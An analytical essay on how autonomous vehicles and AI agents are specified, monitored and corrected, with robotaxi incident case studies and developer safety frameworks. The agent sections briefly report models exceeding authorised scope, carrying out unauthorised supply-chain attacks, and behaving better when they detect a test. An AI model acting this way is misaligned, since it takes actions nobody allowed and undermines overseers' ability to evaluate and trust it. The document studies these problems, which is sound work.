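Sogokon and colleagues explain why ordinary traffic rules are too ambiguous to specify the behaviour of an autonomous system. The rules are meant for people, who can interpret phrases such as "reasonable care", and replacing the word "driver" with "autonomous system" leaves them just as ambiguous. One research group wanted to formalise a German rule that a driver changing lanes to overtake must not endanger anyone behind. The group first had to decide exactly what "endanger" meant, which a less precise specification could have left open.

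Formal rules can also support proofs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that cars following the RSS rules avoid collisions along a lane. It then generates Python code in a way that preserves the proof. A proof can cover every combination of speeds and distances in its model, which is more than testing a car in traffic can cover.

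The proof still depends on the model's assumptions. It cannot show that 8 m/s² is the right value for b_max, or that a sensor will detect the car ahead. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. A regulator could therefore reject the parameters even after accepting the proof.

Turning whole bodies of regulation into formal rules is much harder. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project on unmanned aircraft that formalised only a few passages from Britain's Rules of the Air, which run to some 15,000 words. Formalising all of them would not have been feasible. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, judged that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that tools could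 check.

Fixed formulas can also be too simple for traffic. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, consider physics-based criteria such as RSS insufficient because these criteria leave out what people know about how road users interact. They want the system to assess the risk of each situation as it arises instead of relying on worst-case assumptions. A car that did this might follow more closely when it can see that the road ahead of the vehicle in front is clear. But it would still need a criterion for when a situation is too risky, which Schneider and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

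Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, doubt that stakeholders can specify in advance how an autonomous system should balance its goals. In one of their examples, a factory vehicle is making an urgent and expensive delivery when a safety problem arises. They think it is often nearly impossible to state, even in ordinary language and for a single known situation, what a system should do. Courts can spend a long time deciding whether one human decision was reasonable, and a specification would have to settle countless such decisions beforehand.

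The objection is convincing against a complete specification but weaker against specifying particular values. A regulator need not foresee every traffic situation to set b_max, and a company can rank clearance above lane keeping without ranking every other pair of rules. Stakeholders may also find it easier to choose between two manoeuvres they have seen in simulation than between two abstract weights.

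Harel and colleagues also keep a role for specification. They suggest combining weights, priorities and constraints with components that negotiate between goals while the system is running. They also want systems to explain their decisions, at the time and afterwards, so that developers can judge and adjust them. This assumes that people will sometimes recognise a bad balance between goals only after the system has acted on it.

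## How incidents on the road change the specification

If people recognise a bad balance between goals only after a car has acted on it, somebody has to be watching when it does and be able to change the car or the rules. In *Automated driving and safety*, Burton (2021) argued that it is unrealistic to expect a company to make a highly automated car adequately safe before it enters service and then keep it safe for life. He and McDermid later described how the car, the company and the regulator could each keep checking and correcting the result.

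### Three nested loops

Burton and McDermid borrowed the idea from self-adaptive software, in which one program does the work while another monitors it and adjusts it when the risk rises. They extended this pattern from the car to the company and the regulator:

| Loop | What is observed | Who decides | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic safety management (car) | Sensor performance, surroundings, the car's own condition | Monitoring software or a human supervisor | The car's behaviour at that moment |
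| Continuous assurance (company) | Unexpected events, human interventions, assumptions in the safety case that no longer hold | Manufacturer and fleet operator | Software, tests, maintenance, operational design domain |
| Continuous regulation (government) | Gaps between predicted and actual risk, causes of crashes and near misses, public perception of risk | Regulators and standards committees | Regulations, standards, conditions of approval |

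Suppose the invented robotaxis turn out to be more dangerous in heavy rain than expected. The monitoring software in each car can slow the car when the sensors lose range. The company can compare thousands of journeys, find that its safety case was based on better visibility, and keep the fleet off the road in heavy rain. If every company's cars have the same problem, the regulator can set a common limit.

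The loop inside the car would not need a monitor if engineers could list the conditions in which the car should change its behaviour, because they could write those conditions into the ordinary driving software. A monitor helps against unforeseen dangers only if it can detect something the driving software cannot, so Burton and McDermid want the two to use fundamentally different models of the world. They doubt that even this would close the semantic gap in complex traffic.

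The company's loop checks the safety case as well as the car. Each claim in the safety case should have limits within which it holds, and an observation outside them should trigger a review. Ideally the company would watch leading indicators, which give warning before harm occurs, but Burton and McDermid concede that people may identify many of these only by studying an incident afterwards. In 2023 they knew of no public data showing that anyone in the car industry ran such a scheme.

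In 2022 Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, outlined a process for regulating autonomous vehicles. A manufacturer would write a Safe and Ethical Operating Concept explaining how its vehicles would obey the rules of the road, avoid collisions that would be their fault, reduce the risk of other collisions, and enter and leave their operational design domain. It would then submit a safety case showing that the vehicles do this, which an authority would approve or refuse. An in-use regulator would then take over, and could define "notifiable events" that companies have to report, changing the list as it learned what to look for.

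Burton and McDermid see an advantage in this approach because it avoids the problem of evaluating residual risk before deployment. The in-use regulator would instead compare the accident rate on the road with a target such as 10⁻⁷ per hour. Making that comparison for deaths could take years.

The regulator also has to work out what to correct. Burton and McDermid suggest a rough test, in which a problem at one manufacturer is probably a failure of assurance and a problem at all of them is probably a fault in the specification. Four American cases allow a partial check of this test. In each, it matters whether someone chose the behaviour or the car failed to do what its designers wanted. An authority that objects to a chosen behaviour disagrees with the company about tolerable risk, whereas both may agree that a malfunction was unacceptable.

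### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla made the most explicit choice of the four. In October 2020 it released a test version of its Full Self-Driving software that could roll through a junction with stop signs on every approach. The driver had to supervise the car and remained responsible for it. According to Tesla's January 2022 recall report to NHTSA, the car could make a rolling stop only if the driver had enabled the feature and the car was approaching at no more than 5.6 mph on roads with limits of 30 mph or less. Visibility also had to be sufficient, and the software must have detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.

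Many human drivers do the same to save a few seconds and avoid a jerky stop. At 5.6 mph, or 2.5 metres per second, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² stops in about 1.9 metres, so the risk is small if the software has detected everyone nearby. If it has missed a pedestrian, a full stop gives her, the driver and the software more time to prevent a collision.

NHTSA objected that entering the junction without stopping could increase the risk of a crash, and state laws require a complete stop. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been no safety issues. Officials met the company on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January, after the feature had been on the road for 15 months, Tesla decided to disable rolling stops in nearly 54,000 cars.

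In February 2023 Tesla recalled more than 360,000 cars over several kinds of behaviour at junctions, which again included entering at a stop sign without fully stopping. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but issued the recall. The recall report does not make clear whether the software still allowed a slow roll in some situations or tried to stop and failed, so the behaviour behind this second recall may have been either a design choice or a malfunction.

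### Cruise's pull-over

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her before it stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise explained in its recall report that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software was designed to pull the car out of traffic after some collisions and keep it still after others, and it should have kept the car still after this one. Instead, it moved the car with a person underneath, which nobody had intended. Cruise had chosen the pull-over as a way to reach a minimal risk condition, and it also helped keep lanes clear, a goal the city's fire department shared.

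The episode is therefore mainly a failure to meet the specification, though it may also reflect a choice about how sure the software must be of the type of collision before the car moves again. A rule to stay put after any unexplained contact would have prevented the dragging, but it would also have led to more blocked lanes. It is not publicly known whether anyone at Cruise had weighed these two risks against each other.

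Cruise filed the recall on 7 November, 36 days after the crash. It covered 950 cars, and the new software kept them stationary after more kinds of collision. Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar event with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an average of 15 mph, the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robotaxis would cover about 110 million miles a year. At Cruise's estimated rate, that would mean between one and eleven such events.

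Regulators nearly missed the most important part of the crash, which was that the car dragged the pedestrian after first stopping. Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day, and according to the department, the video it saw ended at that first stop. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it because they were relying on the video to show it.

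The department learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and accepted a $500,000 fine. An official reading a report that omitted the 20 feet of dragging would have learned only that the car braked for a pedestrian whom another driver had hit, and might have found nothing in the specification to correct.

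### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars had a rule for this, and they also had a feature that kept them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation of how the two came into conflict.

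The feature caused no known trouble until Waymo changed how its software predicts the behaviour of other road users. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. The remedy stopped the software from ranking this goal above staying still for the bus. The main events were:

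| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the new software widely |
| 22 September | First known incident that Waymo later traces to the conflict |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 20 November | Austin's school district asks Waymo to stop driving during school travel hours |
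| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car stops for a bus in Austin, then passes it on a remote worker's answer |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces a query into whether the recall worked |

Before the recall, Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop driving for about eight hours a day, in the morning and afternoon, until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district's lawyers made the demand in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), which counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Five occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that it had updated its software, though some of those cars may not yet have received the update.

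Four days later Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped driving or planned to, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo kept driving. Every affected car had the fix by 1 December, when another incident, reported in Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025), convinced the district that the changes had not worked. The district's police chief, quoted in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, said the bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute when the car went by.

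The police chief also told CNN that Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment" (quoted in Futurism's *Straight Bussin*). Waymo's decision to keep driving shows a disagreement about tolerable risk, because the company made it knowing what the cars had done and what the district wanted. The passes themselves do not show one, since nobody seems to have wanted the cars to pass school buses.

The two sides used different acceptance criteria. The district wanted a guarantee that the cars would obey the law, while Waymo compared them with human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The company's chief safety officer said in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that Waymo was safer around school buses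 than human drivers. Even if that is true, the cars could still fail to meet the district's criterion.

Published figures are not enough to confirm the comparison. School Transportation News reports that the district now sees a little over 7,000 illegal passes, so human drivers clearly account for most of the danger, but a fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group encountered and the share it passed. The district's police made a different argument. They told The Texas Tribune (2026) that people tend not to reoffend once they have a ticket, but "The Waymos were not learning". A ticket influences one driver, whereas a software update can correct every Waymo at once or give them all the same fault, as the August release did.

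The incident of 12 January 2026 had another cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then queried remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

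The car responded correctly at first, and the worker made the error, but Waymo had designed a process in which one wrong answer could let the car proceed. Changing only how the software ranks its goals would not fix that process. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

The Atlanta incident that led NHTSA to investigate is also hard to classify. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, near students who were getting off. Waymo said, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible. If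 so, the cause may have been missing information rather than wrongly ordered goals.

More than a year after the first incident, it was still unclear whether Waymo's fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA's query covers 2,895 vehicles, and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

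### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had specified that its cars should treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and a car could also ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, quotes Waymo as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests delayed the replies.

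A check like this can work well for years and then fail suddenly. Suppose 20 remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute between them. At 30 requests a minute, few cars wait long. If a power cut raises the number to 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 15 minutes 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another seven and a half minutes for an answer. Some of the waiting cars will also block cars that have already been answered.

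During San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to Waymo data that city officials cited in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, though one car could have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, emergency staff describe waiting on hold for 53 minutes to reach the company.

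The city's politicians and emergency services objected. The Star's *After power outage, San Francisco wonders* (2025) reports that they also worried about what the cars would do in a major earthquake. The fire department had made the same complaint on a smaller scale in 2023. A car that waits for confirmation protects anyone who might be crossing the junction, but if it blocks the street, it may harm people in a burning building a mile away.

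Waymo chose the confirmation check, so this behaviour reflects a decision about risk. The backlog was a failure, since nobody wants an answer to arrive too late. It is unclear whether anyone at Waymo had estimated how many requests a citywide power cut would produce. The stalled cars would be a risk the company accepted if someone had made that estimate and decided not to pay for enough staff, but a gap in the specification if nobody had made it.

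Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a software change within three days of the power cut. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), presents the power cut as something to learn from. The update was meant to help cars cross junctions with unlit signals "more decisively", as quoted by Smart Cities Dive. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and new training for first responders.

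The update addresses how each car behaves, but some of the trouble came from how the cars affected one another. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street might have required moving them in a particular order. Doing so is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat each car as independent.

### Finding the right thing to correct

Burton and McDermid's comparison between manufacturers would have misled a regulator in the Tesla case. Because only Tesla's rolling stops were at issue, the comparison would suggest weak assurance at Tesla. But the cars were designed to roll through junctions, and more testing would only have confirmed that they did. The school bus problem also occurred at one company, and was caused at least partly by how the software ranked two goals.

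The comparison also needs several companies with similar services. If one company runs nearly all the driverless cars in a city, a fault in the rules and a fault in its cars will look the same in the statistics. A regulator could learn more by asking what the specification required the car to do in the situation. If the car did what its designers intended, they and the regulator disagree about the design. If not, the company has to explain why its tests missed this. The regulator can ask only if the company has written down its intentions and the regulator can read them.

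Specifications sometimes change before anyone is hurt. Tesla disabled a feature that had caused no known injury, and the school bus incidents involved no collisions. People were still exposed to the risk for months. A near miss also has to be seen by someone with a reason to report it. Austin's school buses had cameras that recorded passing cars, but few pedestrians have a camera running when they have a close call with a robotaxi.

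Burton and McDermid note in passing that monitoring would be unlikely to detect a safe and useful behaviour that a company had left out because it could not demonstrate that the behaviour was safe. A car that never makes a useful manoeuvre causes no incident, so over many revisions a fleet could become more and more cautious. The power cut is a partial exception, because the cars' caution blocked streets and the company responded by making them less cautious.

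Correcting one behaviour in this way can create another problem. A car that requests help less often is less likely to stall in a queue, but it crosses more dark junctions without a person checking. More frequent requests don't guarantee safety either, because the person can give a wrong answer, as happened in Austin. There is no public evidence that the update after the power cut has caused a crash. But the school bus problem began with a change to another part of the software, so each correction needs the same scrutiny as the original design.

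Who asks for a correction also matters. A school district that could document the risk to its students asked Waymo to suspend service for part of the day, but it could not force the company to stop, and Waymo refused. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict permits, imposed a similar limit when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country while it worked on a fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

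### What companies have to report

All of this depends on regulators finding out what happened. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. In June 2025 it relaxed the rules, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes and setting a threshold of $1,000 of damage for minor ones. The change spares NHTSA many reports of minor damage, but it does not require companies to report dangerous behaviour that ends without a crash.

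The school bus incidents show the gap between what Waymo knows about its cars and what outsiders know. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known incident on 22 September 2025, but NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report about the incident in Atlanta that day. Because the fleet was covering two million miles a week, NHTSA's investigators reasoned that it had probably done the same thing before. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported a similar gap on 9 January, when Waymo had still not disclosed how many cars had stalled after the San Francisco power cut almost three weeks earlier.

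A duty to report notifiable events, as in the British proposal of 2022, would cover such cases if the regulator thought to list them. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopts part of this idea. It requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. Companies may speak more freely to these inspectors than to an agency that can fine them, although Cruise's conduct suggests that some people will withhold bad news whenever they think they might lose a permit over it.

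Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. Before the law, many violations left no official record because there was no driver to ticket. The law also lets emergency officials direct companies to keep their cars out of an area, which might have helped firefighters during the power cut. In April 2025, the department had also proposed collecting more data on stranded cars and hard braking.

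More reports help only if someone can interpret them. A rise in notices may mean that the cars are driving worse, that more of them are on the road, or that the police are paying more attention. Burton and McDermid ask regulators to distinguish a real change in safety from a passing fluctuation, but leave the method to future research. They also leave open how manufacturers, operators and authorities should divide the work of collecting and analysing the data.

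### Whether testing could have found these cases

Defenders of learning from incidents can reply that no amount of evidence collected before deployment would reveal every problem, so a company that had to find every rare case first would never put a car on the road. The formula that Kalra and Paddock used for deaths also applies to other rare events. Cruise estimated that its failure would occur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, five million miles of test driving would have had a 5 to 39 per cent chance of revealing it. One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a similarly unusual combination of events. A car obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction, something then blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed.

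The reply is strong for these cases but much weaker for the others. Tesla had written down its rolling stops, so anyone who read the specification could have objected in October 2020 without any road testing. Waymo knew that its cars had to stay stopped for school buses and could have used simulation to check whether anything in a new release might override this, though it might still have missed the particular circumstances. A power cut is unlikely on any given day but foreseeable in a city that expects earthquakes. San Francisco's firefighters could have suggested testing for one years earlier, because they had already seen stopped robotaxis obstruct fire engines.

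## The same disagreement over general-purpose AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks through other software. It can write and run code, fill in forms, search the web and send messages. The same agent may book a flight for one person and rewrite a bank's payment system for another. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains the model, other businesses build products with it, and their customers give the agent tasks.

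These parties fit the three layers fairly well. The developer and the deploying business share the management and operations layer, much as a car manufacturer and a fleet operator do. The user belongs to the layer below, along with people who did not ask for the agent's help, such as a patient whose records it opens by mistake.

Their goals conflict in a familiar way. Businesses pay for an agent that finishes a long job without supervision, but an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is also more likely to do something that nobody authorised. Let p be the probability that someone would object to the next step, M the harm if the agent takes it anyway, and c the cost of stopping to ask. The agent should ask when

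p × M > c

As with emergency braking, the threshold for an agent to ask before acting depends on whose losses are counted. If asking takes two minutes of a worker's time and an unwanted step takes ten hours to repair, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an objection is above 1 in 300. If nine-tenths of that harm falls on outsiders and the business ignores their share, the threshold rises to 1 in 30.

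### What does not carry over from cars

Robotaxi companies can compare their cars with human drivers, even if people disagree about which drivers to use. Agents do work from many different jobs, and no national statistics record how often office workers open files they shouldn't. Developers therefore tend to compare a model with the one before it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison resembles the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as good as the old one. It can show progress without establishing that the older model's risk was tolerable.

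A business can give an agent something like an operational design domain by limiting it to one folder or one database. But permission to use a web browser gives the agent access to millions of sites on which nobody has tested it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut off its most capable systems' internet access before it resumed training them in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI cannot narrow the domain this way for customers who are paying for an agent that uses the internet.

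Exposure is also harder to measure for agents than for cars, because agents have no agreed unit, not even an imperfect one like miles. If an agent takes an unauthorised step once in every 10,000 steps, a ten-step task will include one about 0.1 per cent of the time, and a thousand-step task about 9.5 per cent of the time. A developer that tests an agent on short tasks and sells it for long ones will underestimate the risk per task, even if it has measured the risk per step correctly.

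Developers have to rely on tests instead. OpenAI built one to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But by the formula for death-free miles, even 300 independent runs without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, which could still mean almost 10,000 failures in a million tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

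The UK's AI Security Institute found a different pattern when it simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target through software the target depends on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out such attacks without authorisation. The results do not contradict each other, because the tests set different tasks, but people who had each seen only one of them would have very different views of which model was safer.

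A model may also detect that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that a later Astra model showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will not show how it behaves in actual use. Braking software can also perform differently on a test track than on the road, but only because the conditions differ.

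### How developers define tolerable risk

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a framework for the worst risks from their models. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and is voluntary. It covers "catastrophic" risks, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and leaves lesser harms to other policies.

Anthropic names four developments that call for stronger protection:

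- models that help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons,
- models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones,
- models with enough access and cunning to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely,
- models that can automate research, above all research on AI itself.

For each, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" for safety. For known weapons, the argument should show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm through the model. Anthropic does not define either phrase with a number. It concedes that companies' views of good risk assessment may differ greatly, and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

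Anthropic applies a looser test to its own decisions. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report that describes the risk remaining after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and make the final decision on development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Anthropic's leaders could therefore accept a risk that would be too large on its own if they expect large enough benefits, and other people may value those benefits differently.

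Outside reviewers have a limited role. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information a safety researcher would need. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreements, but they have no veto. They get the report within a week of the board and the trust and have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic may act before they respond. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

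OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its safeguard requirements on a model's level of capability. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to such harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical ones also need them during development. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which again leaves the tolerable amount of risk to judgement.

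GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical risk level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and at first restricted its advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing. OpenAI was by then rewriting its safety framework, but its November report on GPT-6.2 still used the High and Critical levels.

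A company that writes its own criterion can also revise it. Anthropic's July update changed its threshold for automated research, which a model would cross if AI made overall progress at least twice as fast as before. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress and AI only restored it to its old level, because nothing in that case suggests that progress will accelerate. The reasoning is defensible, and Anthropic published it, but the clarification made the threshold harder to cross while the company's models were getting better at research.

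### The European code and Californian law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

Each company that signs must define risk acceptance criteria and justify them. For the named risks, the criteria must include measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, such as restricting the model or not releasing it.

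The code goes further than Article 9(5) of the Act, which requires residual risk to be acceptable but gives no method for judging it. The company still proposes the criterion, however. The European Commission can challenge what the company wrote, as an outside authority can in European approval of automated vehicles, but unlike a vehicle manufacturer, the company needs no certificate before it releases a model.

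California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. They must explain how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require an audit. It defines catastrophic risk partly by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. An accident that killed 200 people would exceed this threshold but not OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

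| | Harm covered | Test for the remaining risk | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Existential threats, destabilisation of global systems | Benefits justify the risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI's framework of 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group |
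| EU code | Systemic risks | The company's own criteria, with a safety margin | The company, under the Commission's supervision |
| California's law | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | The company's published framework | The company, subject to penalties |

None of the four sets a maximum probability of harm like the European figure for deaths per hour of driving. Such a limit would be hard to defend, since there is no equivalent of a crash record from which to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But without a limit, two companies can describe the same risk in the same words and disagree about whether to accept it.

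### When a safeguard depends on competitors

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording. Anthropic (2026) dropped this commitment in version 3.0, released in February, and has not restored it in the current text.

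Anthropic now promises to delay a model only in two situations, and only if the model can automate AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |

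These promises do not cover a close race in which even one competitor has weak safeguards. They also do not apply if Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing, because both promises require strong or clear evidence. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its managers at the time.

The main reason it gives is a collective action problem. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports another reason. Under the old policy, the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A strict criterion can therefore lead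 companies to report evidence less honestly.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

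The strength of the argument depends on the kind of risk. Suppose two companies sell similar models and a terrorist will use whichever is easier to misuse. The yearly chance of an attack is 2 per cent if either company has weak safeguards and 0.5 per cent if both have strong ones. While one company's safeguards are weak, the other achieves nothing by strengthening its own. Each can therefore truthfully report that it adds no risk, although together they could cut the chance of an attack by three-quarters. A shared rule would solve this problem better than a promise by one company.

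The argument is much weaker for harm that an agent causes by exceeding its instructions. If two companies' agents each have a separate 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, better safeguards at one company reduce the total risk whatever the other does. A company can't excuse such an accident by pointing to a competitor's unsafe agents, just as a robotaxi operator can't excuse a crash by pointing to another company's dangerous cars.

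Critics also object to how Anthropic presented the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence published on the day of the update, someone who had pushed for the change points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, including if other developers made no similar commitments. The writer accepts that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the post replies that Anthropic could have stated directly that its policy was conditional on competitors, and that the old text stated clearly when the company would pause. The commenter's argument is stronger. A right to amend a promise is different from a condition within it, because anyone relying on the promise can see the condition in advance.

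Comparison with competitors also makes the standard unstable. Robotaxi companies are measured against human drivers, whose safety does not depend on the companies' safeguards, but AI developers are measured against one another. If each developer lowers its safeguards slightly below the industry average, the average falls and the next comparison starts lower. Anthropic has some protection against this, because its board and its trust must both approve a decision that depends heavily on competitors' risks, and it must explain the comparison in its risk report. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

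### Ranking the instructions of developer, business and user

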